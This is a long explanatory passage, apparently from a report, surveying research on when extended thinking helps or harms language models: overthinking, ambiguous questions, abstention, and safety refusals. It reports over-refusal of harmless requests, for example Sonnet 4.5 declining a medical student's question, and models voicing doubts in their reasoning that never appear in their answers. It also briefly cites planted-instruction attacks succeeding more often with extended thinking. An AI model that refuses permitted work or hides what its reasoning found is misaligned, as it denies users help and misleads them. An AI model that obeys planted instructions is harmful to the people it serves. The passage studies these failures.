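The L1 training removed the most thinking from the easy half, but it also lowered the model's score on the hard half by 13 points. The router, which labels each question simple or complex, removed nearly as much and lowered the score by 4 points. Telling the model to give only the answer cut about a fifth of the thinking without lowering the score on either half, so at least that much was unnecessary.

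The researchers compare the router with an ideal one that turns thinking off for every question in the easy half and on for every question in the hard half. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy on easy questions would be 2.2 points lower with this ideal router than with thinking left on. The router is therefore ideal only if saving those tokens matters more than the lost accuracy.

AdaptThink, a training method that rewards a model for being brief as well as correct, did well on both halves. It cut a small DeepSeek model's thinking on easy questions by 82%, while accuracy fell by 0.7 points on the easy half and rose by 1.8 on the hard half. But on the general questions alone, it cut thinking by only 37%, which suggests that brevity learned in mathematics carries over only partly to other subjects.

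Models think longer in response to superficial features of a question. The Qwen models wrote about 42 more thinking tokens for each irrelevant option the researchers added to a multiple-choice question. Models also thought longer when the answer was a number, even for simple facts that required no calculation.

### How thinking can turn a right answer wrong

Overthinking usually just wastes tokens. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call this verbose overthinking to distinguish it from the harmful kind, which turns a right answer into a wrong one.

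Whether thinking helps on balance depends on how many wrong answers it repairs and how many right ones it spoils:

change in accuracy = (share of direct answers that are wrong × share of those repaired) − (share that are right × share of those spoiled)

If direct answers are right half the time, thinking improves accuracy as long as it corrects a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoils of the right ones. But if direct answers are right 98% of the time, there are 49 right answers for every wrong one. If thinking spoiled just 1% of the right answers, it would have to correct 49% of the wrong ones to keep accuracy the same. Thinking that improves accuracy on hard questions could therefore lower it on easy ones.

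On the easy half of Aggarwal and colleagues' questions, Claude Sonnet 4 got 0.7% wrong with thinking on, so thinking can have turned at most 0.7% of its answers from right to wrong. For Qwen3-235B, the limit is 1.7%.

A model can reach the right answer to an easy question while thinking and still give a wrong one. When asked which pop star is known for "Thank U, Next", one model correctly identified Ariana Grande more than once in its thinking, but doubted itself each time and finally answered Lady Gaga. Thinking gives the model no new information on a question like this, only more chances to write down a wrong name and then build on it. In another example, the model correctly concluded in its thinking that Russia has 11 time zones, then answered nine.

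A third example is less convincing because the model's reasoning identified a real ambiguity that the filter missed. The model was asked which layer of the atmosphere protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. It considered both the ozone layer and the stratosphere, which contains the ozone layer, and chose the stratosphere. The benchmark marks this as wrong, but many teachers would accept it.

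### Interrupting the thinking to read off the answer

Caldarella and colleagues measured how often models abandon a right answer by making them answer after every step of their thinking, much as Boppana and colleagues had done. Across five open models tested on questions about images, an average of about 10% of answers were right at some point but wrong at the end. Two text-only models had higher rates. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 finished with 55.8% correct but would have reached 77.9% if it had always stopped at its first right answer.

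This kind of measurement exaggerates the harm because it counts lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, so someone who guessed at random ten times would have a 94% chance of being right at least once, and Qwen3's thinking had about 125 steps. The guesses along one line of thinking aren't independent, so the effect is smaller than that, but it still exaggerates the harm. Caldarella and colleagues reply that if luck were the main cause, harmful overthinking should be more common on multiple-choice questions, but they found it about twice as often on questions without options. That is some evidence against luck being the main cause, but the two sets contained different questions, and those without options may have been harder.

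On AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, all five models were 0.4 to 1.2 points more accurate with thinking than when they answered directly. Thinking changed between 4% and 8% of answers from right to wrong, depending on the model, but it corrected slightly more than that.

Stopping the thinking once the answer had stayed the same for two steps in a row did not help either. It made the thinking 70% shorter, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%, and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1% of answers. Some models go from right to wrong and back to right, and this rule can stop them while they are wrong.

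Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, made a larger and more careful measurement with six open models from OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They divided each stretch of thinking into steps of roughly 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times at every stopping point, so that one lucky guess would count for little. They then found the earliest point with the highest accuracy and compared it with the end:

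| | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with full thinking | Share of thinking after the best point | Accuracy lost after the best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics, the easiest set) | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.9 points |

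On average, 64.3% of the thinking came after accuracy peaked, and accuracy then fell by 9.0 points by the end. The easiest set had the most wasted thinking but the smallest drop in accuracy. Even on that set, full thinking was about 25 points more accurate than none, although this partly reflects how badly some of these models perform without the thinking they were trained to do.

The loss of 9 points is still an overestimate, because the researchers selected the best stopping point after seeing the results. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at every point, so further thinking does no harm. With 16 answers per point, its measured accuracy will typically be off by about 12.5 points. A typical GPQA question has around 22 stopping points, and the highest-scoring one will look about 24 points better than the end by chance. The bias also appears in Guan and colleagues' own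 check, where the estimated loss was 11.1 points with only four answers per point and shrank steadily as they used more.

They also calculated how accurate the models would be if someone knew in advance which questions thinking would help with and switched it off for the rest. Accuracy would be at most about 73%, compared with 72.3% for always thinking. So skipping thinking entirely would have improved the answers to very few questions on these benchmarks. Stopping each line of thinking at its best point would raise accuracy to about 81%, though that figure has the same upward bias.

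### Irrelevant details and familiar puzzles

Thinking does much more harm when a simple question includes distracting material. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote questions such as "You have an apple and an orange. How many fruits do you have?" Between the two sentences, they inserted up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, or pieces of computer code. The answer is always two. They then asked the models to think for different lengths of time.

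Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no thinking. With long thinking, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractions and to about 80% with code. Its written thinking shows how this happened. The model tried to use everything in the question, considered the simple answer along the way, and then went back to the distractions. As thinking got longer, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 held steady with mathematical distractions and improved with code.

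When the researchers let DeepSeek R1 decide how long to think, took five answers to each question and sorted them by length, its accuracy on questions with five distractions fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. This doesn't prove that the length caused the errors, because a model that has already gone wrong may think for longer. When the researchers set the length themselves, R1's accuracy did not fall in this way.

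A model that always answered "two" would get full marks on this test, just as one that always answered "drive" would on a car-wash test where that is always the right answer, so some of the near-perfect direct answers could be a good default guess. A second set of questions, whose answer is usually not "two", makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Gema and colleagues reworded famous puzzles so that they ended in a trivial question. One states that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and then asks how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and R1 again became less accurate as they thought for longer. They often recognised the famous puzzle and began solving it, even though the question didn't require it. Adding distractions helped o3 here, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

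Longer thinking can also lead a model to abandon a sensible first assumption. When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits without thinking first, it relied mainly on hours of study, the best available clue. As it thought for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it a few examples of students with their actual grades largely fixed this.

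These questions were unusual. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, even though one set includes irrelevant sentences. But real requests often contain irrelevant material, such as long documents or earlier parts of a conversation, so the problem may be more common in practice than on standard tests.

### Tasks that are hard to put into words

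In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) took six kinds of task on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they reason in words, and tested whether models from 2024 also do worse.

It was for three of them. In the first, the models saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them too. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned step by step. Guessing would give 50%. Most of the other models also did worse, by smaller amounts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed. The largest drop Liu and colleagues report, 36 points, is between GPT-4o and o1-preview, which are different models, so thinking may not account for all of it.

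In the second task, models had to recognise a face among several that fitted the same description, and all six did worse when they reasoned first. In the third, they had to learn labels that followed a simple rule, with exceptions. Reasoning led them to look for the rule, and they needed up to 331% more rounds of practice to learn all the labels.

Liu and colleagues propose that this happens because language is poorly suited to these tasks. A verbal description of a face leaves out the details that distinguish it from similar faces, and a stated rule leaves out the exceptions. A model that reasons in words then relies on the description, which contains less information than the original.

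On the other three tasks, thinking makes people do worse but didn't hurt the models. It generally helped them spot logical contradictions and choose between options with many features, probably because they know more formal logic than most people and can keep the full list of features in view. It made little difference on a question about tilting glasses of water, which people answer better by imagining the movement. So the tasks where thinking hurts people can suggest where it might hurt a model, but only when the cause applies to both.

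Few people ask an assistant to classify strings of letters. But the same argument might apply to judgements such as whether a sentence sounds natural, where a model's immediate answer draws on patterns that the model can't easily state.

### Comparisons from 2026

The models in the studies by Aggarwal, Gema, Liu and Guan date from 2025 or earlier, and results on newer models are less detailed. On *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions that tend to mislead models, the effect of extended thinking depended on the type of question. Thinking helped when the model had to work out what a speaker wanted rather than take the wording literally. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and the scope of a word, where the model sometimes began with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

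This complicates the case for thinking about every question that might be a trap. The car-wash question requires considering what the person is trying to do, so it resembles the type that benefited from thinking. But a question's wording doesn't always show which type it is.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) similarly reports that longer thinking went together with more failures on questions about what other people know or believe. Ambiguity led models to explore too many directions and change answers that were already right. Limiting thinking tokens reduced the problem, which suggests that the extra length was part of the cause. The models also tended to start from the multiple-choice options and look for a way to justify one. They did better when they had to work out an answer before matching it to an option.

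Researchers still disagree about why long thinking goes wrong. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes several explanations. One is that each step carries some risk of error, so the risks add up, and more capable models do best with shorter thinking. Another is that models keep returning to ideas they have already explored. The paper itself argues that the limit is a model's capacity to attend to earlier text. On the first explanation, if each step had a 1% chance of permanently losing the right answer, 82% of right answers would survive 20 steps and 37% would survive 100. But models often recover. And *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how these models work, reports that checking during thinking mostly confirms the answer the model already has.

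## What should a system do when an easy-looking question is ambiguous?

Almost every question in the tests so far had one right answer. Many everyday questions have none until the person who asked says more, and some never will. They fall into four groups, which call for different replies:

| | Example | A useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Several readings | Who played Annie? | Names the actress and the version, since there are at least three |
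| A missing fact | The vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much do I give my dog? | Asks what the dog weighs, or explains how to work out the dose |
| A false premise | What day of the week is 31 June this year? | Points out that June has 30 days |
| No knowable answer | Will it rain on my wedding day next June? | Explains that nobody can know yet, and perhaps how often it rains there in June |

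The Annie question comes from *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), and the question about the dog's dose comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Researchers use "abstention" to mean declining to give a definite answer, whether the model asks a question, points out a problem or admits that it doesn't know. The groups can overlap. People who defended "walk" as an answer to the car-wash question were in effect arguing that the question was missing a fact, the car's location.

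### What more thought can and can't do

The owners of a 10 kg dog and a 30 kg dog could ask what dose to give in exactly the same words, though the prescription works out at 50 mg for one dog and 150 mg for the other. Unless the owner mentioned the dog's weight earlier or the model can look it up, the model can't work out which dose is right, however long it thinks.

Thinking before answering can reveal that a question lacks necessary information. For example, if a question asks for a drug dose without giving the patient's weight, a model that writes "dose = 5 mg × weight in kilograms" and then looks for each quantity in the question will notice that the weight is missing.

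*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether models can work out which fact they need. Each problem lacked one fact, and the model had to choose the question whose answer would make the problem solvable. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must work out how many are left, so it should ask how many she had at the start. Leading models from 2024 and early 2025 chose correctly more than 80% of the time on school mathematics, but only 40–50% of the time on logic and planning problems. Part of that gap arose because the logic problems offered 38 options on average, while the mathematics problems offered three or four. But models also chose the wrong question for problems they could solve when they had all the facts.

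### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They compared two open reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built on. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average when they should have. As s1.1's thinking budget grew from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it got more answerable questions right but became no better at abstaining, and on one dataset it became worse. Its reasoning often included doubts that were missing from its answers. Raising the effort level of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects.

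Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made a more direct comparison. They took 582 school mathematics problems, deleted one necessary number from each, and gave models both versions:

| | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Abstained, number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
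| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote nearly three times as much when a problem was missing a necessary number, yet it abstained far less often than GPT-4o. In 95.5% of cases, its reasoning included doubt about whether the problem was solvable, on average by about the second step. In at least 79% of cases, then, it expressed that doubt and still didn't abstain. When given only the question "What is the value of a?", it reasoned for several minutes and answered 2.

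Training is a likely cause. If a model is rewarded only for a correct final answer, and every practice problem has one, it can get more reward by guessing than by abstaining. But o1, also a reasoning model, abstained more often than any other model in the table, so reasoning training doesn't necessarily have this effect.

Newer open models show the same pattern. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with at most 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions were better at answering than at abstaining, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. The ordinary versions showed the reverse. The reasoning models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their thinking.

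Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small models with a reward that shrank the longer a model kept thinking after that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and thinking shortened by 44%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points. A brief check for missing information may therefore be enough, as long as the model acts on what it finds.

### False premises

Thinking helps somewhat more reliably with false premises, which people often miss too. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into requests that ranged from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim. When the same models did more thinking, accuracy on false claims rose from 63.3% to 68.3% for GPT-5 Mini and from 68.6% to 73.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still failed to reject about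 a quarter of the false claims.

With thinking, Qwen 3 8B gained 12.5 points on false claims but lost seven on true ones, which suggests that it improved partly because it had become more inclined to disagree. Thinking also made models more decisive. On claims that were neither clearly true nor clearly false, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 18.5% to 5.0%.

A model that objected to every premise would score perfectly on questions with false premises. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) points out that most real questions have true premises and reports that poor premise-checking makes the answers to those questions worse.

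### Recognising ambiguity without mentioning it

Su and Cardie gave 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but when asked to answer the questions, no model sought clarification more than about 5% of the time. The recognition rates overstate how well the models detect ambiguity, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous.

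Newer models rarely ask for clarification either. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, analysed 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked important information. The seven models they tested, from small open ones to frontier models, asked a question in fewer than 11% of those cases. These requests are closer to everyday use than the trap benchmarks, but they include more than just easy-looking ones. A model can also answer a request well even when it lacks a detail.

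More thinking may even lead a model to ask fewer clarifying questions. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its effort level rose above "low". It seemed to spend the extra tokens on improving its answer. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), by contrast, found that reasoning-oriented models asked more than others. It also found that people seldom ask when someone's wording is ambiguous, and that in most of these cases the ambiguity seemed deliberate, to keep the conversation efficient. So a model that rarely asks isn't necessarily making a mistake.

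### When asking beats assuming

Consider again how many fluid ounces there are in a pint. A model could reply in four ways:

- Answer the likeliest reading: "16."
- State the assumption: "16, assuming you mean a US pint."
- Cover both readings: "16 in the US, 20 in Britain."
- Ask: "Do you mean a US or a British pint?"

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the user means a US pint. Reading the stated assumption takes one extra second, reading both answers takes three, and replying to a question takes 15. If the stated assumption is wrong, nine users in ten notice and spend 15 seconds correcting it, and the tenth makes the mistake. The expected costs in seconds are then:

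silent assumption = 0.2 × cost of a mistake

stated assumption = 1 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × cost of a mistake)

A mistake might cost 30 seconds if the user is just curious, or ten minutes if they have to start a recipe again:

| | Curious user | Cook |
|---|---|---|
| Silent assumption | 6 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Stated assumption | 4.3 seconds | 15.7 seconds |
| Both readings | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
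| Question | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |

Asking the user which reading they meant is better than silently assuming one when a mistake would waste more than 75 seconds. If the system states its assumption, asking is better only when a mistake would waste more than about nine and a half minutes. Answering both readings is best for both users, because the two answers fit on one line.

An answer can't always cover every reading. Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions had more than four readings each on average. If someone with two friends called Sam says "Text Sam that I'm running late", the assistant can't text both without bothering the wrong one, and stating its assumption after sending the message is too late. Even if the assistant is 95% sure which Sam the user means, asking saves time when a mistake would waste ten minutes, because guessing would waste 30 seconds on average, twice as long as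 asking takes.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, a system that makes this kind of calculation. It lists what the user might mean, estimates how likely each possibility is, simulates the user's replies, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the effort of asking. On simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied about as many of the user's preferences as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, it asked fewer questions and relied more on their corrections. Because the users were also simulated, the experiments don't show how much real people would mind the questions.

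The researchers also found that covering several readings can work very well. When they asked Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed actors from several versions. With more than minimal thinking, its direct answers scored higher than any method that could ask questions. However, the scoring didn't penalise length, and a user who wanted one name might dislike a longer answer.

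Asking for clarification is also pointless if the model couldn't answer the clarified question. According to *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), models' mistakes on ambiguous questions often come from a lack of knowledge. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer should say so instead of asking.

### Do people mind being asked?

Clarifying questions can annoy people and give them more work. In rules for its models quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), OpenAI warned that trivial questions can waste the user's time and suggested stating an assumption that the user can correct. It also told models to consider how serious a mistake would be, giving the example of sending an ex a text message meant for a spouse.

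The evidence on people's preferences mostly favours asking, but it comes from situations where they might expect questions. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people searching for a product answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and 66–84% found the system helpful. Some gave up because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Between 12% and 17% of their answers contradicted the description of the product they wanted, so people's answers can be wrong even when the question is good. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) reports 16.6% less dissatisfaction in web searches where people used clarification options, but these people had chosen to use them.

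A more recent experiment found a drawback that users may not notice. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an AI assistant. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before making a recommendation. These participants were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the recommendations. They also accepted more recommendations unchanged, including ones that broke a requirement in their instructions, such as installation within a week. They were more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned something the assistant had asked about.

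Stating an assumption avoids the extra exchange and shows the user where the answer might be wrong. Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether it also keeps people checking the answers. Stating an assumption works only when one assumption is much more likely than the others. "Assuming a US pint" is reasonable if most of the people asking are American, but "assuming your dog weighs 10 kg" would be a poor guess for most dogs. A better reply to the dog's owner gives the rule of 5 mg per kilogram and asks for the weight.

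## Does thinking first make answers safer and more honest?

The usual limit for paracetamol is eight 500 mg tablets a day, or 4,000 mg. Suppose the person asking about it has taken two doses of a cold remedy since the morning, each containing 1,000 mg of paracetamol. They have already used half of the day's limit, so they can take only four more tablets. If they take eight, they reach 6,000 mg, one and a half times the limit.

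The question looks routine, but the cold remedy the person has already taken may also contain paracetamol, and a model has to make that connection. Thinking first might help, because before giving a number the model can write down that the person has taken a cold remedy. It can then ask which remedy it was, or tell the person to count the paracetamol in it. But thinking won't make the answer safer if the model only writes down that the usual maximum is eight tablets.

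Other requests put someone else at risk, for example when a person uses ordinary-sounding words to ask for help with a crime. Most research on thinking and safety measures how often models refuse requests like these. Thinking made some of Anthropic's models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it made four smaller open models either more willing to help in general or more cautious in general.

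### Teaching models to reason about written rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes the unsafe answers and needless refusals of earlier models to two causes. The models had to respond instantly, and they had to infer OpenAI's safety rules from large numbers of labelled examples without ever seeing the rules themselves. For o1 and related models, OpenAI changed both:

1. It trained a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety material.
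2. It showed a model the rules relevant to each request and collected its thinking and answers. A second model, which also had the rules, filtered out the poor ones.
3. It deleted the rules from the prompts and trained the reasoning model on the rest, so that the model learned to recall the rules and apply them in its thinking.
4. It used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a grading model that could see the rules.

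In an example OpenAI published, a user wants an untraceable way to pay for a pornographic website so that the police can't find him. In its thinking, o1 considers that running such a site may be legal, notes that hiding from the police suggests something illegal, and decides to refuse.

A model could avoid every harmful answer by refusing everything, so a fair test also measures over-refusal, or declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. OpenAI reports that o1 did better on both measures than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But o1 differed from those models in many ways besides thinking, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the thinking contributed.

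OpenAI later changed its training to reward "safe completions", according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI graded GPT-5 on whether its answer was safe, rather than on whether the request deserved a refusal, so the model can help in general terms and leave out dangerous details. On prompts designed to get around its safety training, GPT-5's thinking model responded safely 99.5% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the topic, and its fast model 93.4% to 97.8%. These are again two different models, so thinking may not explain the whole gap.

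### Predicting a refusal from the first token

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether thinking really helps in this way. They used four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. Most of the harmful prompts disguise their purpose, and most of the harmless ones look harmful. Four classifiers judged each final answer, and it counted as a refusal if at least three of them agreed. With thinking on, the models did badly:

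| | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Difference in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 7 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 8 points |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 14 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 29 points |

Like the selectivity score for the car-wash questions, the last column is a difference between two rates, here correct refusals minus mistaken ones, so a perfect model would score 100 points. The scores are low partly because these prompts are hard. On an older set of plainly harmful requests, Qwen3-8B complied only 11.9% of the time.

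Ri and colleagues first looked for signs that the model had decided whether to refuse before it began thinking. Much like Boppana and colleagues, they trained a probe on the model's internal activity, in this case to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The probe used activity from the last layer at the first token of thinking, and the researchers tested it on prompts that weren't in its training data.

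In pairs of one request that a model later refused and one that it later answered, the probe gave the refused request the higher score 84% to 95% of the time. When predicting whether the model would refuse a single request, the probe was right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and answers weighted equally, compared with 50% for guessing. A second probe, which was given only the token the model had written, did little better than guessing. The signal stayed weak through most of the request and rose sharply near the end.

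A good prediction doesn't prove that the model has already decided. The probe may be detecting how harmful a request looks, which would predict the outcome even if the thinking affected the decision. Ri and colleagues also accept that an early decision isn't necessarily a fault, since some requests are immediately clear.

### Does the rest of the thinking change the outcome?

The researchers therefore tested the thinking itself. For each prompt, they had the model think eight separate times and cut each stretch of thinking off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length, or left it whole. They then sampled eight answers from each cut. If q is the share of those eight answers that are refusals, their measure of disagreement is

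disagreement = 4 × q × (1 − q)

This measure is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Coin flips would average 0.875. The models averaged less than 0.2 even after the first 20% of their thinking. The lowest possible score above 0 is 4 × ⅛ × ⅞ = 0.44, when one answer differs from the rest, so all eight must have agreed in more than half of the cases.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. According to the paper, the model answered immediately after each cut, so the test shows that answers from the same cut agreed with one another. The model could refuse every time after 20% of the thinking and comply every time at the end, and disagreement would be zero at both points.

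Sentence-level analysis gives better evidence. Ri and colleagues used three leading models to label each sentence of the thinking for 500 prompts as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of the stretches of thinking contained a swing between the two. The researchers then sampled 100 answers from just before each swing and 100 from just after it. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the swings made no statistically significant difference to the answers. About three quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already went one way. The swings that did matter nearly always moved the answers in the direction the words suggested, so real deliberation happened, but not often.

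The researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, and compared the majority decisions. Thinking left 70% to 97% of decisions unchanged, depending on the model and the set of prompts. It made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more willing to comply with both harmful and harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B became more cautious with both. No model improved on both harmful compliance and over-refusal.

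Up to 30% of decisions changed, which is a sizeable effect, but the changes on one set of prompts came with opposite changes on the other. Making the models think longer than usual changed little.

Reminders to consider safety had a similar effect. When Ri and colleagues inserted one into Phi-4-Reasoning's thinking, harmful compliance fell from 47.3% to 33.3%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 38.5% to 70.4%. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, all three methods that intervened in the thinking also reduced swings by more than 60%, so the model seemed to deliberate less.

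Training on safety-focused examples changed the models more. One method cut Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6.0% to 44.6%. Ri and colleagues consider this trading one mistake for another. However, the difference between the model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests also grew, from 7 to 25 percentage points. Some of that growth could be because the model originally complied with almost everything, which left little room for a difference.

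### The same comparison in leading models

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic compares four of its models with extended thinking on and off. The standard test uses about 6,000 handwritten prompts. The harder test uses 140,000 generated prompts, in which harmful requests are less explicit and harmless ones come with elaborate justifications.

| | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on | Over-refusals, thinking off | Over-refusals, thinking on |
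|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, standard | 0.47% | 0.26% | 0.80% | 0.56% |
| Opus 4.5, standard | 0.43% | 0.18% | 0.74% | 0.93% |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard | 2.63% | 1.47% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Haiku 4.5, standard | 1.55% | 1.05% | 0.33% | 0.20% |
| Opus 4.6, harder | 0.89% | 0.75% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| Opus 4.5, harder | 0.87% | 0.58% | 0.95% | 0.71% |
| Sonnet 4.5, harder | 1.56% | 1.65% | 11.69% | 5.32% |
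| Haiku 4.5, harder | 0.95% | 1.81% | 7.15% | 4.87% |

Thinking improved both figures in five of the eight rows, although Sonnet 4.5's small drop in over-refusals on the standard test could be due to chance. For Opus 4.6, it improved both figures on both tests. So thinking can do more than make a model more or less willing to answer overall.

The largest change was in Sonnet 4.5's over-refusals, which fell by more than half when the model thought first. Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a long justification as suspicious. When someone who claimed to be a medical student described a hospital presentation in detail and asked for common symptoms of chemical exposure, it refused, partly because the details seemed intended to make the request look legitimate. Opus 4.6 recognised that the question itself was harmless and answered it.

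These gains are small in absolute terms because the models made few mistakes without thinking. On the standard test, thinking prevented about one harmful answer from Opus 4.6 for every 476 harmful requests. If one request in a thousand is harmful and thinking costs 0.62 cents per request, as in the earlier example, preventing one harmful answer costs about $3,000. That is cheap for preventing an answer that helps someone injure another person, but expensive for preventing one that is merely in poor taste.

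Anthropic also designed the tests and trained the models that took them, which may make the results look better than they are. Older figures also suggest that thinking helps. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the share of harmless responses from Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 98.45% to 99.06% with extended thinking, though the margins of error overlap.

When Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it no longer separated those with thinking on from those with thinking off. The combined results for developers' use of the model were 96.34% harmless responses to harmful requests and 0.09% over-refusals. Anthropic had updated the tests by then, so these figures don't show whether Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.6.

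### Why the results differ

Model size might explain some of the disagreement. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 reasoning models on 1,128 harmful requests and compared thinking on and off within the Qwen3 family. Thinking made answers riskier in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), safer in the mid-sized ones, and riskier again in the largest (235 billion). Gao and colleagues attribute the largest model's result to an "always-help" tendency, in which a capable model treats a harmful goal as a reasonable premise and works out how to achieve it.

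One very large model is weak evidence for a trend. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the overall safety score rose from 33.8 for the smallest model to 51.4 for the largest, which has 671 billion parameters, but Gao and colleagues didn't test those models with thinking off. The benchmark also contains no harmless requests, so the mid-sized Qwen models may have become safer partly by refusing more requests of all kinds.

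Qwen3-8B became more compliant with harmful requests in Ri and colleagues' test. It is a mid-sized model, so size can't explain the change, and the prompts are a more likely reason. Most of the harmful prompts in that test hide their purpose, while Gao and colleagues drew theirs from a broad pool of harmful questions. Thinking had a similarly mixed effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, cutting its harmful answers by about a third on the standard test but nearly doubling them when the requests were less explicit.

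Thinking gives a model more time to consider the reasons given in a request. If the reasons are genuine, as with the medical student, the model is less likely to refuse when it should help. If they are false, its reasoning may lead it to help when it should refuse. A better model can more often tell genuine reasons from false ones, which would explain why both Opus models gave fewer harmful answers on both tests. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, but it fits most of their results.

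Thinking first can, however, make even a strong model easier to manipulate. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the Opus 4.6 system card, cites a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in the material a model reads. Extended thinking raised the attacks' success rate against Opus 4.6 from 14.8% to 21.7%. Anthropic did not see this effect in its other tests of such attacks.

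Small open models are therefore a poor guide to whether thinking makes a leading model safer, though they may be more useful for studying how the thinking works. Ri and colleagues found a similar early signal in five more models, one with 32 billion parameters, and leading models may well settle on an answer early too. That wouldn't contradict Anthropic's results, because a model can settle early and still choose a better answer when thinking is on. To compare outcomes properly, someone would have to give the same disguised and harmless prompts to small and leading models, with thinking on and off.

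### Recommending honesty

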